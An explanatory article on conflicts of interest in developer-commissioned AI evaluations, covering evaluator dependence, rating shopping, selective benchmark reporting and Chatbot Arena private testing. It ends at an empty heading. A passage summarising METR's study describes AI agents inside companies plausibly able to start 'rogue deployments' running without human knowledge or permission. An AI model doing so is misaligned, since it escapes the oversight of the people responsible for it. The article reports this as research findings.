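# Vendor-commissioned evaluations of AI models and the conflict of interest behind them

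## Who tests AI models, and why does it matter?

Companies that develop AI models test them before release and publish some of their findings. They also hire outside firms to run some of the tests. In these vendor-commissioned evaluations, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Other outsiders test models for no fee or without the developer's help, and several governments run testing institutes. Most public knowledge about what AI models can do and how dangerous they are comes from this testing, and developers are involved in most of it. Developers also benefit from results that make their models look capable to customers and safe to regulators. People working in AI governance disagree about how much to trust such results and what arrangements would make them more trustworthy.

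### Tests, scores and documents

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including useful tasks such as repairing a faulty program and dangerous ones such as planning a cyberattack. Early evaluations worked like a school exam, in which the model answered questions and somebody marked the answers. Current models use tools and work through tasks of many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the tester now has to build a "harness" around the model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let it carry out the task. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". It can change results a great deal, so a low score can come from a weak test as well as a weak model. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the model's limit in a simulated hacking exercise from 10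 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A single score can hide several choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know its source (the comparison site Artificial Analysis), the version of the test (a selection named MATH-500), the part of it used (advanced mathematics) and the scoring method (plain accuracy).

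Developers report such results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model at release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the card from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On biology alone, that card covers a virology test and a DNA-screening test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, computational-biology tasks from the firm Faculty, human scores for comparison, and thresholds for ruling a danger in or out. A system card consists largely of results. A risk report is a separate document in which a developer argues from results that the risk from its models is acceptable, and its reasoning can be flawed even when every number in it is right.

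### Who relies on the results

Developers are the first to use the results of these tests. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members typically decide whether to release a model. Staff first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests those too, and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. Developers take these later steps only if the model crosses the threshold, so a first test that underestimates the model can lead them to skip the steps.

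*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how several groups outside the company use evaluation results. Buyers use scores as stand-ins for qualities they cannot assess themselves. Investors direct money towards high scorers. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on public leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. Journalists amplify some changes in scores by covering them and ignore others. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

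Comparisons between AI models used to appear mainly in peer-reviewed papers, but they now reach readers mostly through press releases and company blog posts. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) point out in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that the model's builder uses these to highlight results on benchmarks it chose.

Professional buyers do not rely on benchmark scores alone. The practitioners in *More than Marketing?* (2024) found benchmarks helpful for comparing models but often insufficient for a final choice, and those working on products and policy went on to build internal tests or assess models in other ways. Such testing is a real but partial check on developers. A law firm can find out in a week whether a model drafts its contracts well, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the model would help a stranger culture a pathogen. On questions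 like that, nearly everyone outside the developer depends on what the developer or its chosen testers report.

### Who controls each kind of evaluation

The developer holds the data, logs and model access that evaluations need. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers therefore control most of the process: what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. The common kinds of evaluation divide these powers differently.

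| Kind of evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the developer's own staff run the test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Commissioned: an outside body tests for a fee | Developer | Developer | Developer, or both parties by contract | Developer | Whoever the contract names, often with a say for the developer |
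| Invited: an outside body takes no fee but needs the developer's access | Developer, by admitting or refusing | The evaluator's own funders | Evaluator, within the access it gets | Developer | Evaluator, within the terms of access |
| Fully external: outsiders test the public product | Evaluator | The evaluator's own funders | Evaluator | No special grant; the evaluator uses what any customer can use | Evaluator |
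| Governmental: a public institute tests | Government | Taxpayers | Institute, by agreement with the developer where testing is voluntary | Developer, usually by voluntary agreement | Institute, within any such agreement |

Each row of the table describes a general type, but actual contracts don't fit these types neatly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found mostly bespoke, confidential agreements whose terms regulators and the public usually don't see. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had earlier or deeper access. Even fully external researchers depend on the developer to some extent, because it can close their accounts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) records proposals for safe-harbour agreements to protect good-faith testers from suspension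 or legal retaliation.

The term "third-party evaluation" covers every row except the first. It can refer to testing by a paid contractor or by an academic with a subscription, so a reader who sees it in a system card learns little about the tester's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines an embedded evaluator as one who gets employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. An embedded evaluator could in principle be paid or unpaid.

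Of the forms of control in the table, access is the hardest for evaluators to escape, because they can find another funder but only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

### What a conflict of interest is

In a 2009 National Academies report, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest might be the patient's health and the secondary interest a fee from a drug company. For someone evaluating an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model does. Secondary interests include selling the model, winning the next contract, and being invited to test the next release.

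By this definition, a conflict of interest exists before anybody has done anything wrong. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that a conflict requires only the potential for biased behaviour, not any specific act. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's case, and people do not take this as an admission of bribery. Pointing to a conflict therefore never proves a result false. An evaluator's good character does not remove the conflict either, because readers cannot inspect character and must judge by the circumstances.

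"Conflict of interest" is not a useful term if it covers every motive. Researchers have careers, favourite theories and opinions about AI, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that such interests come with the job. A conflict arises when someone makes expert judgements on behalf of others and a competing interest threatens to displace the one recognised as having priority. Published evaluations fit this description because buyers and regulators act on them. An unpaid evaluator can also have a conflict, for example if the developer might respond to a harsh report by refusing permission to test next year's model.

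Developers that test their own models have a clear conflict of interest, which Brundage and colleagues call structural. The same company that pursues capability, speed and market position also decides when its product is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

### Why people want outside testing

Readers cannot check most published results. Reuel and colleagues assembled 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported any score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Counted by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. Where their reports overlapped, developers filled in none of the required fields, while outsiders filled in 16.6%.

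The 98.2% figure shows how rarely anyone repeats a measurement, but it is not the share of claims that rest on a developer's word, because the collection includes thousands of minor models and the single reporting party is sometimes an outside leaderboard. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test harnesses and settings could explain much of this divergence without anyone having skewed the results, but a reader with one score and no settings cannot tell which explanation applies.

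A second reason is that developers bear only part of the harm when they overrate their safeguards. They can face lawsuits and lose customers, but some of the harm falls on users and on people who never chose to use the product. A company that bore all the harm from its errors would have a strong private reason to test well. One of the central motives Brundage and colleagues give is that the people most affected by these systems have little ability to scrutinise them.

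Testing before release by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also identified safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues, who say outside review guards against groupthink as well as bias. UK AISI gives similar reasons for its own existence and adds that an evaluator without a conflict of interest can choose which risks to look for. The institute has an obvious stake in that argument, but an internal team under a deadline may not have the same freedom, and even honest answers to its assigned questions can miss risks those questions don't cover.

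### The case for developers testing their own models

Developers argue first that they have the knowledge to test their own models well. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know the system and how it was developed, and that few people anywhere combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as virology. Outside methods also vary in quality. In OpenAI's own hacking exercises, for example, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during a long task. An outside evaluator using a plainer harness would have reported a weaker model, and underestimating a dangerous ability is a more serious error than overestimating it.

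Outside testing is also slower and harder to arrange. To repeat a developer's test properly, an outside team needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking scheme, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange. Models change up to the last weeks before release, and a developer's staff can retest them in an afternoon, while an outside firm needs a contract and a secure connection. Outside testing also adds a security risk. Some tests require a version of the model with its safeguards reduced, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model, or instructions for misusing it, might leak. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that developers have good reason to withhold some details, such as how they think an attacker would build a weapon.

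Cost also matters. Kalkar and colleagues, who are critical of self-assessment, accept that internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how a customer uses the model. A company that uses it to draft emails may not need outside verification, but one that uses the same model to screen job applicants may need it.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has reasons to want accurate test results, because a dangerous failure would badly hurt the company. Its interests match the public's while it is measuring, but diverge later, when it decides what to publish and how to interpret a borderline score. If this argument is right, the remedy should focus more on reporting and on decisions near a threshold than on who runs the test. But commercial pressure also affects measurement when a launch date limits how thoroughly staff can test the model.

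Nobody serious disputes that developers must test their own models, but it does not follow that they should be the only testers or should decide what outsiders may publish. Part of the access argument is circular, since outsiders lack access because developers have not given it. On confidentiality, Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (hired specialists who try to break into a client's systems) under controlled terms. The shortage of expertise is harder to answer, because even a contract that grants access overnight does not produce more virologists who also know how to get the best out of a language model.

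The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test its claims by different methods and supply missing expertise. It wants developers to bring them in "where appropriate", with timing and depth that suit the risk. Kalkar and colleagues object to this discretion because it makes independent evaluation depend on the goodwill of a few companies. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes assigning the work case by case, using nine criteria, because conflicts of interest have to be weighed against the skill and information each test requires. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that performs it, and would not call a product team's check of its own product an audit.

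### Who tested the models in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most capable of their time. It traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisation behind it, and then traced those organisations to their funders.

Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally. Others did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card. Outside evaluation was also limited because the same organisations recurred across developers, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funded the outside evaluators. The study found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance allocation alone would produce.

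Concentration of this kind limits what readers can infer when evaluators agree, though it does not show that any funder influenced any result. A second evaluator's matching finding adds less if both evaluators rely on the same donor, who may favour certain risks and methods. If that donor withdrew, both evaluators could disappear at once. Funding can also be mixed within a single organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and publishes benchmarks, charges partners at least as much as industry consultants do, commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and holds some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI discloses all this on its website, but most readers of a system card will learn less than this about the evaluators named there.

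The 68% is a share of evaluations cited in system cards, and it counts an afternoon's benchmark run the same as a month's investigation. Some evaluations are also partly internal and partly external, such as when a developer's staff run a virology test that SecureBio built. A different rule for classifying these cases could change the percentage.

The study notes that it is limited to what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them. An unnamed evaluator's funding can't be traced, so the map could understate both how much outside testing happens and how much of it developers pay for.

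## How can dependence on the developer bend an honest evaluator's findings?

An evaluator that depends on a developer can favour that developer at several points without writing anything false, because few of the decisions in an evaluation have a single correct answer. Somebody picks the evaluator and agrees what it will test. The evaluator decides how long to spend on elicitation, how to interpret unclear results and how to word the report, and then somebody decides whether to publish it. Two competent teams could describe the same borderline result as "some evidence of risk" or "no clear evidence of risk", and each could defend its wording.

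### Bias without dishonesty

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most professionals with a conflict of interest slant their conclusions without noticing. They call this "moral seduction", because the pressures build up gradually and each decision feels justified at the time. Economists who study auditing, by contrast, have usually assumed that auditors choose between doing the job properly and colluding with the client's managers.

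People with a stake in a conclusion tend to focus on evidence that supports it and to examine contrary evidence more critically. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hacking task that the developer hopes it will fail. The evaluator may record a failure and move on, but spend two days checking the task for flaws if the model succeeds. The extra checking is good practice, but an evaluator who does it only for unwelcome results will report too many results that favor the developer.

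An evaluator's own earlier decisions add to the pressure. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a doubtful accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor must either accept that too or admit the first mistake. An AI evaluator could face the same choice if it accepted a developer's safety argument for one model, then found the argument weak when the developer reused it for the next.

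*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gives the theory some support. It reports an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five hypothetical cases where accounting rules offered no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. When the auditors valued the disputed items themselves, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. No real client or fee was at stake, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in practice, where the pressure is stronger but mistakes also carry penalties.

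Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could set such a bias aside when they had a reason to. In one experiment, paid volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation and a private one that only the researchers saw, and earned a bonus if the private figure was close to impartial experts' valuation. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the agents believed what they had said in public. If AI evaluators behave the same way, their sincere assurances that they felt free to report their findings are weak evidence that they were unbiased.

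Critics have questioned whether this research justifies reform. Nelson, responding to the 2006 paper, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. Defenders of the profession also point out that auditors risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Moore and colleagues accept this, but doubt that a distant and uncertain penalty can outweigh the immediate reward of pleasing a client. They add that an individual auditor's career may depend on a client the firm could do without.

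### The ties between evaluators and developers

A paid evaluator usually hopes for another contract. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one. Fees can affect an evaluation before testing starts, because a developer can choose a firm it expects to be lenient, and the firm can accept a narrow scope to win the work. Fees can also affect how the firm interprets and words its results. Some auditors charge little for a first audit in the hope of earning more later, which makes the client more costly to lose. In theory, large firms should resist pressure better than small ones, but research on this has been inconclusive. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so even a large evaluator would struggle to replace one as a client.

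Future access matters even to evaluators that charge nothing. It is most likely to affect how they negotiate scope and decide what to publish, because developers are most likely to object at those points. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, has long worked under this constraint. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post from its early years, lists developers' willingness to grant access among the factors that would shape its future testing. An evaluator that loses access cannot warn anyone about the next model, so a conscientious one might conclude that softening a criticism serves the public. That could be right in a single case, but an evaluator that reasoned this way every time would never publish a harsh report.

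Some evaluators also sell developers other services, most relevantly training data. A firm might employ specialists to write example answers, sell those answers to a developer, and then use the same specialists to grade the developer's model against its rivals. The model has learned to answer the way these specialists prefer, so they are likely to grade it generously even if nobody leaks the test questions. This tie therefore affects the design and scoring of the test as well as the wording of the report. Auditors faced a similar problem with consulting. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue, although researchers still dispute whether consulting fees biased their audits.

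If an evaluator's staff own shares in a developer, they lose money when a finding delays a release or frightens investors. The main danger is that this influences how they interpret a serious finding and when they publish it. Clear rules do not always prevent such holdings. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein describe how partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. Auditing standards forbade this, and the partners knew that regulators were about to examine their holdings, yet few of them complied in time. Diversified holdings of AI shares, such as Epoch AI's, give an evaluator little reason to favour one developer over another, but a finding that hurt the whole industry could still reduce their value.

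An organisation can refuse all company money and still employ people who hope to work for a developer one day. Such a person might press less hard for extra tests or interpret a doubtful result more favourably. Moore and colleagues note that companies hire their auditors far more often than auditing firms hire from their clients. They also argue that when staff move in either direction, the two organisations develop a common identity, which can influence judgement even when nobody is looking for a job. They cite research in which even a superficial connection with one side of a dispute led people to interpret ambiguous information in that side's favour.

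The last of these ties is a shared social world. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve research organisations that publish AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. He found people moving between all three, and charities funded by investors in AI companies supporting the evaluators. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, a university research centre and a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if evaluators of oil companies had similar ties. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less.

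Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but does not identify any finding that they changed. He says his argument is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, rather than anyone's conduct. Evaluators also have to learn how to test frontier models somewhere, and AI companies are an obvious place. Shared beliefs do not always favour developers. Many of the charities on the map fund work on catastrophic risks from AI, and an evaluator who expects such risks may read an ambiguous result as more alarming than it is. Shared beliefs probably have the most effect when evaluators choose what to test, because people who worry about the same few dangers may all overlook another one.

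### Issuer-pays and evaluator shopping

Even evaluators with none of these ties can contribute to a misleading picture if the developer decides which of their reports to publish. Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings. A company that borrows by issuing bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to default, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Several recent proposals would bring a version of it to AI by licensing private verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

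In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) mathematically modeled a rating agency paid by the issuers whose investments it rates. Each investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency announces a fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer then either pays the fee and has the rating published, or refuses and pays nothing. The agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly later defaults. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take its ratings at face value.

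Under these assumptions, an agency inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. This is more likely when many investors are trusting, when failures are rare, or when the issuer brings repeat business. Issuers can also shop for ratings by collecting proposals from several agencies and buying only the most favourable. In the paper's analysis, shopping can make a market with two agencies less efficient than a market with one. A second rating could give investors more information, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating.

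In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies would have no reason to inflate a rating if issuers had to pay before seeing it, but issuers could still keep a poor rating private. The researchers therefore also recommend compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produces. By the same logic, an AI evaluator with a fixed fee has less reason to flatter its client, but its contract does not stop the client from looking for a more favourable evaluator.

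Rating shopping also happens in practice. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* also reports evidence of it in the corporate bond market.

Reputation may restrain AI evaluators less than it restrains rating agencies. When a highly rated bond defaults, everyone can see that the rating was wrong. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, nothing may ever happen to expose the error.

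### A worked example of selective publication

Shopping for a favorable rating can mislead readers even if no evaluator inflates anything. Bolton and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which rating agencies report their information truthfully. Noisier information makes the agencies disagree more often, so issuers gain more by shopping. AI evaluation is also noisy in a way that can make honest evaluators disagree.

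Suppose that 1,000 AI models, half of them good and half bad, each have one honest but imperfect evaluator. The evaluators report favourably on 80% of the good models and 30% of the bad ones, which makes 400 good models and 150 bad ones with favourable reports. A reader who sees a favourable report should therefore be 73% confident that the model is good, since 400 of the 550 models with such reports are good.

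Now suppose that each developer privately tries four evaluators and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. The chance that all four evaluators report unfavourably on a good model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. For a bad model it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. About 499 of the good models and 380 of the bad ones will have a favourable report to publish. A reader who knows what the developers did should be only 57% confident that a model with such a report is good, little more than the 50% they started with.

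| Evaluators tried | Good models with a favourable report | Bad models with a favourable report | Chance that a model with a published favourable report is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 76% | 57% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

Nobody in this example lied, and the published report is identical to the one a reader would have seen if the developer had tried only one evaluator. Checking that report for errors would not reveal the problem, because the missing information is in the reports the developer kept private. If the developer published all four reports and only one was favourable, the chance that the model is good would fall to about 6%. If all four were favourable, it would rise to 98%.

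The calculation assumes the evaluators make mistakes independently. If they share methods, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the developer will gain less by trying more evaluators. If all four always agree, the reader can keep the original 73%. Real evaluators probably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement.

Readers also rarely know how many evaluators a developer tried. If one and four evaluators seem equally likely, a reader who sees a single favourable report should be about 63% confident that the model is good. That is too high if the developer tried four evaluators and too low if it tried one. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) analyses this uncertainty for credit ratings. In its model, issuers end up disclosing any rating that investors know exists, and can withhold ratings only when investors are unsure whether there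 are any. Investors allow for the missing ratings in the price they pay, but they still learn less about an investment's value from the published ones, so they make worse decisions.

Outsiders can't easily count how many tests of AI models are run. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with on an unreleased model, and they discuss the work under codenames. Developers understandably want to keep unreleased products secret, but if other evaluators follow similar rules, there may be no public record of an evaluation that ends without a report.

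### Evaluators that take no fee

An evaluator can avoid some of these pressures by refusing developers' money. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. It also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. However, it does use significant free access to developers' models. If evaluators depended on developers mainly for fees, METR should be largely independent of them.

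METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the dependence that remains in unusual detail. In this pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

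METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a developer's approval before publishing its evaluation reports, so these terms gave it more independence.

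Other terms favoured the companies. A company could leave the study silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says in its executive summary that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It acknowledges that this reliance affected the study's design, including the silent exit option, and some smaller judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

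METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures, and there is some reason to believe it. Its main finding was unflattering to the companies, and some of the details they removed would have supported its key claims. An evaluator might also reasonably leave out a weak and marginal criticism even if it had no relationship to protect. But METR is assessing its own judgement, and the research on unconscious bias suggests that people do this badly. The omissions may matter little to a reader who wants to know whether the industry as a whole faces this risk, but they matter a good deal to one who wants to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well.

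The silent exit option creates the same problem as the unpublished reports in the worked example. A company that expected an embarrassing finding could have withdrawn, and readers cannot tell from a list of four participants whether a fifth had started. If METR had not offered this option, fewer companies might have taken part, or none. METR calls the pilot a step forward but says it was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to set clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

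## How can a developer's benchmark results flatter its model?

A developer can slant its model's benchmark scores, even though they seem harder to slant than a written judgement about risk because a fixed rule produces them. The developer decides which scores to publish, how many versions of the model to test and how much help the model gets during the test, and sometimes it has also paid for the benchmark. Each of these choices can make the model look better than it is while every published number remains accurate. They can also make it look weaker when the developer would prefer a low score on a dangerous ability.

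*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a score as the model's real quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise. If a developer has exploited noise, a second test of the same model will usually give a lower score. A bias recurs whenever someone repeats the test in the same way, so detecting it requires a different test.

### Choosing which benchmarks to report

The simplest way is to leave out the benchmarks on which the model does badly. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will score higher on about ten of them by chance. Each developer could then publish an accurate table showing only the ten or so benchmarks on which its own model scored higher.

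Developers also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question separates AI systems best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the strongest ones can do, so an old benchmark becomes less informative as models improve. But when a test is missing from the results table, readers can't tell from the table whether the developer dropped it because every model now scores 95% or because its new model has fallen behind.

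A reader can tell these cases apart by comparing the table with the developer's previous one and with rivals' tables from the same months. If rivals still report a benchmark and their scores on it still differ, it remains useful for comparing models. Independent tests of abilities that the developer advertises also help. Meta's 2025 announcement of its Llama 4 models, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, promoted strong results on widely reported benchmarks and, for one model, the capacity to take in more than 10 million tokens at once. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* also reported good results on standard tests, but found that the models performed poorly on long texts.

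### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. Suppose that ten of them are equally good and would each score 70% on an endlessly long test. The real benchmark is short, so each measured score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose also that the developer publishes only the highest score.

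If a developer tests ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70%, and publishes only the highest result, the published score will usually be too high. When the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the ten results lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. The published score will therefore average 70 + 1.54 × 1.5, or about 72.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. The chance that all ten variants score below 70% is only one in 1,024. A rival's model that is truly two points better but is tested only once will lose this comparison slightly more often than it wins.

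| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement when the developer publishes the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

Real errors are rarely independent, because all the variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score and gives no variant an advantage. If half of the variance in the errors comes from this shared luck, the overstatement for ten variants falls to about 1.6 points.

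Variants can also differ in real quality, so choosing the top scorer can yield a better model. If the real differences have the same spread as the random errors, the top scorer of ten will score about 3.3 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. A developer can therefore truthfully say that testing helped it find a better model, even though the published score exaggerates how much better it is.

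A reader who knows the number of variants and the size of the random error can estimate the exaggeration. Without that information, the best check is to test the released model on new questions. The chosen variant's good luck does not carry over to them, so its score should fall towards the true value.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

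*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. They found that some developers were testing several private variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they never released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

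"The Leaderboard Illusion" could not show that Meta had picked its top scorer, because the researchers could not see the private scores. Instead, they entered their own models on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

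The site's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that enters many variants and keeps the best takes advantage of that noise.

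LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

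The identical copies allow a rough check on these claims. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if these were the usual 95% intervals. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high. That is far less than 100, but it can still change a model's rank, since the two copies were only 17 points apart and four rivals ranked between them. More votes would reduce this inflation.

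Singh and colleagues also described an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter private variants if the site had capacity. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for the developer Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and states that Cohere had never tested models privately before the researchers began their experiments.

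Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper put open models' share under 9% and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure counts only fully open-source models. By the paper's own numbers, the share rises to 38.6% of the data if it includes models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private.

After the dispute, LMArena began labelling a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that stopped at ten would have avoided the label and kept about two thirds of the advantage it could get from testing 50. By April 2026 Arena had removed that threshold, and a model that developers have tested anonymously now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the benefit of a lucky result.

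Under its new rules, Arena still does not publish the scores of variants that developers discard. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena still allows several variants, gives the results to the developer privately and lets it withdraw an unreleased model during testing, though nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins.

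Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argues that the hidden scores would help people judge how well each company builds useful models. LMArena's best argument for private testing is that it helps developers find their best model, which benefits users too. Publishing all the scores after a release would keep most of that benefit, but rivals would learn something about how the company experiments.

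### The Llama 4 episode

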